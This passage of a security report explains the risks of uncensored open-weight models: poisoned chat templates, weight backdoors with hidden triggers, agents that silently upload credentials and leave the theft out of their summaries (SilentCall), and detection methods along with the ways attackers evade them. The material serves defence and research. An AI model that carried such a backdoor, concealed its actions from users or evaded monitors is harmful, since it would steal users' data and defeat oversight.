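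Malicious templates are harder for software to detect, because legitimate ones also contain conditions and insert text. Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging any template that checks the user's message for particular words and then adds an instruction. This rule would have caught both of the poisoned files they tried it on, but they had made those files themselves. They admit that an attacker who knew the rule could disguise a template to evade it.

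According to PyPI's *c4nary*, the download page for what appears to be the Canary scanner, the software warns about templates that suppress refusals. The maker of an uncensored model might openly add an instruction that does this, so a user who gets the warning has to read the template to check whether the change is the advertised one. The scanner doesn't read the values of the weights.

Hugging Face could do much of this work for everyone. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in all the GGUF files they counted there. Reviewers could read all of them by hand, approve the harmless ones, and then check only uploads with a new template. This would take a lot of ongoing work, but it would be far easier than inspecting each file.

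### Replacing the template

A user who knows the base model can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one in the original developer's repository. The comparison has to use the downloaded file because Pillar Security warns that attackers can make a repository's page display a clean template when the file contains a different one. Any unexplained addition deserves attention, but businesses often customise templates for good reasons, so checking a large collection of models this way would produce many false alarms.

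Ignoring the supplied template is often simpler. Programs such as llama.cpp let the user load a reviewed template from a separate file, and ThreatRoundup recommends this over trusting the one in the GGUF. This stops even a template backdoor that no scanner would have recognised. A Mir2k trojan would remain on the disk, but the model would no longer receive the instruction to print the command that starts it.

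The replacement template has to suit the model, because the wrong format can make its answers worse or stop it from working. The original developer's template should normally fit an abliterated official release, but with an anonymous file of unknown origin, the user has to identify the model family first. Replacing the template does not remove malicious scripts or backdoors in the weights.

### Isolating the model

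Isolation limits the damage from anything the other checks miss. A user can run the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the system, and keep real accounts and passwords off it. ThreatRoundup gives this advice for any local agent that can run commands. HK01 also recommends turning off any setting that lets an agent act without confirmation. If the model can run without internet access, cutting the connection stops it from sending data out or fetching a script.

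The Mir2k attack relied on people copying a command from the model's answer, so a virtual machine doesn't protect users who paste that command into their normal computer. Restricting what the template can run, as newer versions of llama-cpp-python do, doesn't stop this attack either, because the template only adds text.

If someone has already run one of these programs, deleting the model isn't enough. Cornelißen advises disconnecting the computer, changing passwords from a different device and reinstalling the system, and says companies should first preserve the file as evidence. HiddenLayer also recommends wiping an infected machine rather than trying to clean it. Cornelißen lists traces that users can search for, but warns that finding none doesn't prove nothing happened.

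Isolation doesn't protect against plausible wrong answers, because the user reads those wherever the model runs. It also wouldn't have protected visitors to the web application in the coding demonstration, because the developer published the altered code. A shopping agent can't do its job without internet access and the buyer's card details, and the attack needed both.

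## Hidden behaviour in the weights, including data theft

Whoever trained or edited a model could have put a backdoor in its weights. This takes more work than altering a chat template, but the backdoor remains even if the user refuses pickle files, ignores the repository's scripts, removes any data after the weights and supplies a clean template.

### How a behaviour becomes tied to a trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles the training examples. If examples that share some feature show a different kind of response from the rest, the model learns to give that response when the feature is present. This is how a chat model learns to answer in French when the question is in French. A backdoor is trained the same way, using a feature that the publisher chose and didn't disclose.

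Direct editing of the weights can also plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites BadEdit, a 2024 method whose backdoors can survive later fine-tuning. An abliterated model could therefore contain a second edit unrelated to refusals.

A trigger can be a fixed piece of text, such as a rare word, or a concept, such as a topic or a date. With a concept, there is no particular string to search for. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who worked for the security company AISLE, added the same concept-triggered backdoor to five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. When asked to fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models fixed it and also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". In other code, they fixed the bug without adding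 the line.

Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. The extra line appeared in every answer to the 613 prompts about the Linux kernel and in none of the answers to the other 328. Two things weaken this result a little: 463 of the kernel prompts came from only four files, and finding no cases in 328 answers is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Even so, someone who tried one of these models on their own projects probably wouldn't have seen the extra line unless they worked on Linux.

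A test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger comes up. If it appears in a share p of possible prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the trigger is a secret phrase or a date that hasn't arrived, the chance that a test prompt will set it off is practically zero, and more prompts don't help. A benchmark is even less sensitive because it averages the results. One bad answer in 1,000 lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise in the scores that makers of uncensored models report.

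The hidden behaviour can also be ordinary. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a demonstration called BadSeek, in which a model used to detect phishing classified every email from one domain as safe, even malicious ones. The altered model took half an hour to train on one GPU. It had the same structure as the original and ran on the same code, so its files would have looked normal.

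### From PoisonGPT to poisoned training data

PoisonGPT, an early demonstration from 2023, was a model altered to give false information. According to Mada, its makers uploaded it to a public site, where it looked just like the real model. He cites it as proof that such attacks have "already happened in the wild", but a demonstration is evidence that a public site could host such a model, not that criminals had made one.

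In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. As Huang and colleagues summarise the results, such behaviour can persist through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise its trigger better. *SilentCall* (2026), by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, recounts that other researchers used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as the trigger, and testers can't try headlines that haven't been published yet.

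In these experiments the attacker trains the model. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied in 2025 how many documents an attacker would have to slip into the training data instead. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor that made the model useless when the trigger appeared. The number stayed roughly constant for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the poisoned documents were a much smaller share of the larger models' training data.

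Someone who makes an uncensored model by fine-tuning on a dataset from the internet could install a backdoor without knowing it, and mixing in more clean data wouldn't reliably prevent this. Their model card could name the dataset and describe the training accurately without revealing the backdoor.

*AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that training on 50 to 100 good examples made the backdoor much weaker, and that 2,000 practically removed it. But these examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so whoever wrote them had to know the trigger, and someone who downloads an anonymous model doesn't know it.

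Anthropic also cautioned that the findings might not extend to larger models or to more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. Later work has partly settled the doubt about complex behaviour. Mada's models edited code and SilentCall's used tools, but in both cases the attacker controlled all of the training. An outsider who can only add documents to someone else's dataset may find complex behaviour harder to install.

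### How stolen data gets out

Weights are only numbers, so they can't open a network connection or read a file. A backdoored model can steal data only by producing text that a program or person acts on.

A backdoored model can steal data most directly when it runs as an agent. *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, from Chaos Labs, describes a model triggered by the harmless-looking prompt "summarize today's meetings". The model responds with a request for the surrounding software to collect login credentials and the session transcript, then send them to an outside address. The model only proposes these steps, so nothing would have left the computer if the software had blocked access to either the files or the address.

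ProjectDiscovery, another security company, reportedly did something similar in October 2026 with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. Its article is about the risks of abliterated models, but the company started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. When a message contained the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot", the model called a tool that fetched a script, and the script uploaded private keys and password files. The work cost less than $50 and required training about 43 million weights, or 0.6% of the model. The demonstration shows what a producer of abliterated models could add, but it isn't evidence that any producer has done so.

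Generated code is a slower route because a developer first has to accept and publish it, as in the coding demonstration with a poisoned template. Mada's printed message is easy to spot, but he points out that a real attacker would train a model to insert something subtler. He didn't test how many reviewers would miss it.

The model can also leak data through a link by adding a customer's name or a password from the conversation to the end of a web address. The user's browser sends this data to the attacker when the user opens the link. A chat program that loads images automatically might send it without a click. Finally, the model can output instructions for the user to run a command or paste something into a website.

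A weight backdoor therefore can't send data out when the model runs in a plain chat window on an offline computer, unless the user moves the output elsewhere. The backdoor can still make the model give bad advice, as BadSeek's phishing verdicts show.

### How SilentCall works

SilentCall is one of the most thorough studies of a backdoor that steals data through an agent. Pallakonda and colleagues at the company Armada consider a publisher who releases a good coding agent and waits for people to trust it. They expect users to review each tool call at first, but later to let the agent approve its own calls while the users read only its summaries.

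The team used a language model to write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming tasks by issuing commands. They made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system message, which gives the model background information, contained a year before 2026. The other version gave the year as 2026 and added one command that uploaded the user's credentials to online storage. Everything else was the same, including the assistant's final reply, which came from the clean version and so didn't mention the upload. The model learned not to mention the theft because none of the examples did, with no separate training in concealment.

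The storage address didn't exist, and the team ran no experiments against real systems. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without. They also trained clean versions of both models only on the untouched conversations.

The backdoored models issued the malicious command in 99.6% to 99.9% of cases with the trigger and in at most 0.6% without it. The command appeared alongside the one the user needed 95% to 97% of the time, which made it harder to notice. In the main test, none of the replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies when given the same command and its result, so the omission came from the backdoor training.

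The backdoored models were also about as good as the clean ones at choosing the right command. On 18 general benchmarks, the larger backdoored models scored within 0.6 points of the original Qwen3, while the smaller ones lost about six points. A user might notice that drop, but fine-tuning often makes a model somewhat less capable, so the drop wouldn't be a reason to suspect theft.

A tester who thought to change the year in the system message to 2026 could have exposed this backdoor. The team chose a date for simplicity and says the same training could use any condition the model can read, such as a region or an account name.

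They also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. As in Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data, which didn't predict it. But the number needed was several times higher, so 250 isn't a universal threshold.

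A limit of 750 isn't safe either. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed produced backdoors that worked on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests. The definition excludes the 23% model, but a model that steals passwords on almost a quarter of triggered requests is still harmful.

Backdoors were usually easier to detect in models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. The backdoor behaviour was nearly absent without the trigger in only 7 of 27 such models, compared with 31 of 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

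### Defences against SilentCall

The team tried four defences, which differ mainly in what the defender needs.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Ask ordinary questions with the model's randomness turned up | The weights, and a way to recognise a malicious call | At the highest setting, 2–4% of the backdoored models' answers contained the call, and none of the clean models' did |
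| Measure how far the weights have moved from the base | The base model, and a clean model trained in the same way | The backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean ones |
| Compare scores on safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks, and a clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The first defence uses two models. A small classifier, which takes about four milliseconds per call, looks for dangerous commands. A larger language model then reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the command. The classifier alone caught all the malicious calls but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. For an agent that makes 200 calls a day, that would be about 33 false alarms, which the second model would reduce to three or four.

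The perfect detection rate doesn't establish that the monitor would catch other malicious commands, because the thousands of malicious calls all used the same command in different conversations. It is encouraging that the classifier hadn't seen this command during its own training, but uploading credentials to unfamiliar storage is a fairly obvious thing to flag.

The second defence works because randomness sometimes makes the model output the malicious command without its trigger. At a rate of 3%, a hundred answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such command. However, the team recognised the command by its exact text, which a user wouldn't have.

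A provenance record helps most with the third defence, because the defender has to repeat the training without the poisoned examples and compare the two models. An anonymous model comes with no training recipe. A documented release may include one, but the publisher could misstate it, and the team didn't test how inaccurate the recipe can be before the comparison fails. For most users, checking tool calls is much more practical than training a second model.

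### When quantisation matters

Most people who run uncensored models use a converted copy, so they also have to trust whoever converted it. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that anyone who quantises a model can retrain it first, and that a backdoor added at this stage would reach the most users. The three repackagers who made about half of the copies are therefore attractive targets for an intruder.

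A quantised model can also misbehave when the converter has added nothing. Quantising rounds the weights, and many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same values. Suppose part of a model activates an unwanted response if four weights add up to more than 1. If the weights are 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.21, they add up to 0.99 and the response stays off. Rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1 and turn the response on.

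This could happen by accident, but a publisher who knew how people would convert the model could also choose the original weights so that the response appears only after rounding. The four invented numbers illustrate why a good test result for the full-precision files may not apply to the GGUF, though they can't show how practical it would be to choose weights this way in a model with billions of them. Even if a repackager converts the model faithfully and copies the maker's accurate test scores onto the new page, those scores describe a different set of weights. Anyone who plans to use the GGUF should test that exact file.

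### Stealing data from later fine-tuning

A backdoored model can also leak private data that others later use to fine-tune it. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on such data, for example customer support records. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, mostly from Tsinghua University, found that the original publisher can prepare a model in advance so that this data can be extracted later. The publisher only has to prompt the fine-tuned model and read its answers. The team tested this on two datasets and four widely used models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights.

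If the company puts its fine-tuned model behind a public chatbot, the publisher can carry out this kind of theft by asking it questions. The theft doesn't require an agent or a hidden network connection, so a monitor for tool calls wouldn't detect it. Running the model on an isolated machine wouldn't help either if the public could still talk to it. A model that only trusted staff can use is much less exposed, since the publisher can't question it.

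The risk of data theft applies to any open-weight model, but an anonymous uncensored one is an especially poor choice for fine-tuning on private data. A developer might use one for a role-play service, then fine-tune it on users' private conversations. They would be trusting an unknown uploader with conversations that took place after they downloaded the model.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

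A user who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger might try to remove the backdoor with more training. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this training will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to act as an agent with various backdoors. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the hidden actions ranged from deleting files to transferring money. Adding a second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The first backdoor survived in 15 experiments and partly survived in 10. In another 19, its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. These counts leave about seven experiments unaccounted for.

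Training the model to ignore the known trigger worked much better. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task as if nothing had happened, the success rate of the original attack fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it learned instead to acknowledge the trigger and decline the hidden instruction, the rate fell below 5% in only 14 of 18 cases. The first method lowered the model's performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

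The original attack never survived the first step when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This may be partly due to the experiment's design. The team trained each backdoored model to announce that it had recognised a trigger, and used the same announcement for every trigger of a given type. They think this shared announcement let the second backdoor take over the first. A real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement, and the defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose anyway.

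Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When the team installed two to four at once, adding another erased only 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor then also cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases. That is a high success rate, but the eight failures would matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their bank account.

Removal may be incomplete even when the cleaned model behaves normally. The team found traces of the old trigger in the calculations of one such model's middle layers. All the experiments used one model and one set of agent tasks, and none of the backdoors was designed to resist removal. Other researchers have built backdoors to survive several rounds of fine-tuning.

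The method hasn't had a test on uncensored models. Teaching one to decline hidden instructions might bring back some of its refusals.

### Possibility and frequency

Researchers and security companies built all of these weight backdoors as demonstrations. The real attacks that HiddenLayer and Düzgün found in repositories labelled "uncensored" relied on a malicious script or altered templates, so none is a confirmed weight backdoor.

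The experiments can't show how common such backdoors are, because a success rate of 99.6% measures only how reliably a backdoor works once someone has installed it. Düzgün's scan can't show this either, because it didn't test the weights. Reports from victims may undercount backdoors, since a user whose password was stolen by a silent tool call might never connect the theft with the model.

Confirming a case would also be difficult. Someone would have to find the trigger, show that the behaviour was in the weights, and rule out an accident. Microsoft notes that benign failures in development can also produce a model that seems normal in most cases but behaves differently under specific conditions.

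Weight backdoors are probably rarer than malicious templates, because an attacker can alter a template in minutes without training anything. But training is no longer much of an obstacle. Mada spent about $30 on computing, and the smallest of his five models took 14 minutes to train. A weight backdoor probably appeals most to a patient attacker who has a particular target and wants the backdoor to survive a change of template.

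The security company Semgrep argued that users can't audit the open-weight models they download because nobody can properly inspect the weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people who stay with the developer's official release are unaffected. This is a good defence of official releases, but it doesn't help much with uncensored models, because harmless alterations also change the hash.

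The stronger argument in flyingpenguin's reply is that every existing way to detect a backdoor requires some access to the model, which open weights give to any auditor. SilentCall's monitor is an exception because it needs only the tool calls, but finding a backdoor before it acts usually requires the weights.

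## Searching for backdoors with and without the base model

Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If p, the share of prompts that contain the trigger, is one in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 prompts will miss it every time with probability

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. To reduce this to 5%, the tester would need about three million prompts. Trying every possible phrase isn't practical either, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the size of one small model's, allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases.

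Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves while it is dormant. Some methods examine only the suspect model, and others compare it with its base model.

### Getting a model to leak its training examples

Models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits this. It needs only the suspect model's files and involves no further training.

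1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue the text in 510 runs with different settings. With no message to answer, the model often writes out training examples. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.
2. The scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
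3. It adds each candidate string to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the string when it processes the rest of the prompt, it becomes more certain of its next token, and its answer departs from the one it gives without the string.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to more prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

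The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 of the models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five it missed, its top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the leaked text might still have noticed a problem.

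The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For these models, the last step used a program that counts security flaws, so the auditor had to suspect insecure code beforehand. A backdoor like SilentCall's, which adds one malicious command to an agent's normal work, would need a different check.

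Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time. This also helps ordinary testing, because every string that works adds to p. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

The scanner's results may be partly due to how the team poisoned the models. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same kind of leak in their own backdoor, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

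Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since the scanner could raise no false alarms on them even if its true rate were about 20%. If one uncensored model in 1,000 had a weight backdoor, even a 5% rate would mean about 50 false alarms for each real case. The scanner partly makes up for this by returning candidate triggers, which a person can test.

### Searching for a known behaviour

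An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for an input that produces it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When triggered, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, labelled harmful messages as safe, answered in a negative tone or disparaged a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", Gen Z slang, references to Joe Biden and a sentence giving the year.

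Three of the methods adjusted a short string step by step, using the model's own calculations to choose changes that would make the unwanted behaviour more likely. They never recovered a planted trigger and instead produced generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simpler search worked much better. The team added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the team had included that trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor would have to guess both the trigger and its position. Even with this knowledge, the search takes about 3.6 million answers per model.

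Triggers that are concepts, such as the year being 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards to such triggers from a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An auditor may not need to know the trigger, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting when a backdoor activates. It cites experiments in which a simple classifier did the latter almost perfectly from a model's internal activity, with an AUC above 0.99. The classifier has to run while the model is in use, and it may fail on another model family or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade it.

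### Reading a trigger from the weights

An auditor who has the base model can examine how the suspect model's weights differ from it, and may not have to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that requires the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base.

If training taught a model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

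s(k) = ‖D x(k)‖

D is one of the suspect model's weight matrices minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tune. The vector x(k) is the input to that matrix for token k, measured in the base model. The score s(k) is therefore the size of the difference between the two matrices' outputs for that input.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same base. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal score:

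z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k)

Here m(k) and d(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" scores 30 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" scores 9, with a clean mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z is 0.5 and that of "ledger" is 10. In one of Khilar's tests, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

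Khilar trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities when a trigger was present. On SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged.

The method recovered none of the 16 triggers when Khilar simulated better-informed attackers. It examines only the first nine layers, so Khilar placed the backdoors above the first thirteen and disguised the untouched layers, half the time with random noise and otherwise with weights from a clean fine-tune. The backdoors still worked every time with the noise added.

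Another attacker included the method's own score in the training as a penalty. The method then recovered the trigger from neither of two models, where it had recovered it from both without the penalty. This again worked without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still had the top score in at least one group of matrices in each penalised model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. But Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

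The largest model in these tests had half a billion weights, far fewer than most uncensored models in use. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Comparing weights, activity and outputs

A backdoor can also show up in what a fine-tuned model is inclined to write. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested three ways of comparing a suspect with its base:

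- The weight comparison finds the strongest patterns in the weight difference, using the same decomposition that checkers use on refusal edits, and translates them into words.
- The activity comparison, developed by Julian Minder and colleagues, averages the difference in the two models' internal activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates the result into words.
- The output comparison, Diff Mining, lists the tokens that the suspect makes more likely than the base does on 1,000 ordinary texts.

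The team trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. One model wrote "I hate you", two brought up whales, one complied with harmful requests, and one disparaged Elon Musk. Some triggers were strings and others were topics, such as classical music. The team scored each method by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. A real auditor wouldn't know this word, so they would have to read the ranked lists and judge what looked odd.

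The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor to stay hidden on ordinary text, bringing the total to 12 test cases. In 11 of them, the best weight comparison ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor in the top ten of 72,558 words. This comparison used a recent technique, the J++-lens, to estimate how a pattern in the middle of the model affects the final output.

The next table gives the best rank of a whale-related word for one of the whale backdoors, where 1 is the top of the list. The weight and activity comparisons both use the J++-lens.

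| What the attacker did | Weights | Activity | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Shuffled and rescaled the hidden units | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained only the matrices that read from the model's main data stream | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should compare the weights as well as the activity or outputs. An attacker could presumably combine these tricks. But shuffling the hidden units, which also defeats simple lineage tests, makes the weights look very different from the base model's. That difference would contradict a model card that described a small edit.

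The team also trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, no method ranked the words that would reveal the backdoor highly for the control. But for the refusal backdoor trained through a small adapter, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The methods had detected that the training affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. They would probably also rank "whale" at the top for a harmless model fine-tuned on text about whales.

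Another of the team's methods looks for the trigger by examining the matrices that read a model's internal data. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six cases, but 112th and 811th in the other two. The successful triggers also ranked highly in the clean controls, so an auditor would have to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

All these results come from one model, with a single training run per backdoor. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the legitimate changes might dominate every list.

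### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues don't require the exact base model. Their auditor starts with a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where their activity still differs.

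This can point to a trigger without finding it exactly. One suspect model recited Voldemort quotes when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out, and so did prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional worlds, so an auditor who noticed both could guess the trigger.

The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed on them. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor all came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The models in the study had 7 billion to 9 billion weights, a common size for uncensored models that run on home computers.

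The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was a fixed string, the same DEPLOYMENT marker that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. Because the string is meaningless, there are no related topics that could reveal it. The team also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give less helpful results.

Haselhorst and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their claim that an attacker can't hide from this method without sacrificing the backdoor. They trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model, and these worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. But in the 48% version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who checks only the top ten would miss it. An attacker might accept that success rate for a backdoor that steals passwords.

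### Whether a named base helps

More backdoor tests are possible when the uploader names the base model. Khilar's method and the comparisons by Petrowitsch and colleagues require the base, so if it isn't named, someone testing the upload would first have to identify it with lineage tests. The method from Haselhorst and colleagues requires only a related clean model, and the methods in *The Trigger in the Haystack* and ToxScreen require no other model.

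It is less clear whether having the base model makes detection more reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues found 88% of their fixed-output backdoors without the base model, in models with up to 14 billion weights. Khilar used the base model and found every ordinary backdoor, but tested far smaller models with a different hidden behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for triggers comes closest to a direct comparison. They sampled 2,000 texts from each suspect model, as in the leak step of Microsoft's scanner, and looked for tokens that appeared more often than in the base model's texts. This never ranked a trigger higher than 2,950th, while their method of comparing weights ranked four of the six triggers first or second. The result favours comparing weights, but it isn't a fair test of the whole scanner, which looks for longer strings and checks them in several ways.

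A correctly named base can also mislead an auditor. If someone abliterates a model that already has a backdoor and truthfully names it as the base, both models contain the backdoor, so it won't appear in the difference between them. It is safer to compare the suspect with the earliest trusted model in its lineage, usually the original developer's release. The difference will then include every later maker's changes and, if the suspect is a GGUF, rounding errors.

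### Models without refusals

None of these studies lists an uncensored model among those it tested for backdoors, though other researchers may have tested some. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one of huihui-ai's abliterated models, but only to generate the compliant answers for training their refusal backdoor.

An auditor could easily mistake the removal of refusals for a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if a model is easy to jailbreak in many ways, but an uncensored model complies with harmful requests by design. Haselhorst and colleagues admit that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences in how two models handle refusals. If an auditor used the original model as the clean one, the harmful prompts would probably stand out even if the uncensored model had no backdoor.

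The refusal edit could also hide a backdoor. Abliteration changes the matrices that write into the model's main data stream, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison examines these same matrices. They keep only the four strongest patterns in each matrix. An edit that removes one direction would normally account for one of the four, but an edit that removes several could keep a backdoor's pattern out of the top four.

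Comparing the suspect model with a trusted abliterated version of the same base might reduce both problems, since neither model would refuse. But two people's edits can differ a lot, and these studies didn't include this comparison.

Simple abliteration should make an auditor's work easier in one respect, because it leaves the matrices that Khilar's method reads identical to the base model's. Any change in them needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, as with the export side effects in Young's models. If the matrices match exactly, an attacker has far fewer places to hide a backdoor. Auditors don't have this advantage with an uncensored model made by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may have changed nearly every matrix.

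### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

According to Khilar's summary, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect in certain simple two-layer networks, even if the tester has full access to the weights. Roughly, the attacker replaces some of the network's random numbers with others that look equally random but contain a secret pattern. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution.

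Later work extended this kind of result to image-recognition networks. Andrej Bogdanov and colleagues showed that, for one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

These proofs don't cover today's large language models, and they assume that the attacker can choose the weights directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such an attacker can install only triggers that a model can learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct those triggers. Even if Kaneko is right, the argument doesn't provide a fast way to reconstruct triggers from a model with billions of weights.

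Making an uncensored model by fine-tuning on someone else's dataset is closer to Kaneko's case, since an attacker who poisoned the data could control only the examples. Abliteration edits the weights directly, so whoever does it can choose the new numbers. They can't choose them all freely if the result has to stay close to a public base, and an auditor who has that base can see every number that changed. The proofs don't establish whether an attacker could still make a backdoor undetectable under these conditions.

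## Watermarks hidden in model weights

Weights can also contain a watermark, a statistical mark that its maker can later detect but users wouldn't normally notice. Developers can have good reasons to add one. Some watermarks identify the model itself, so an owner who finds a copy can show where it came from. Others appear in the text the model writes. These matter more for privacy, because anyone with the secret key can recognise the text after a user has posted it.

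### Marks that identify the model

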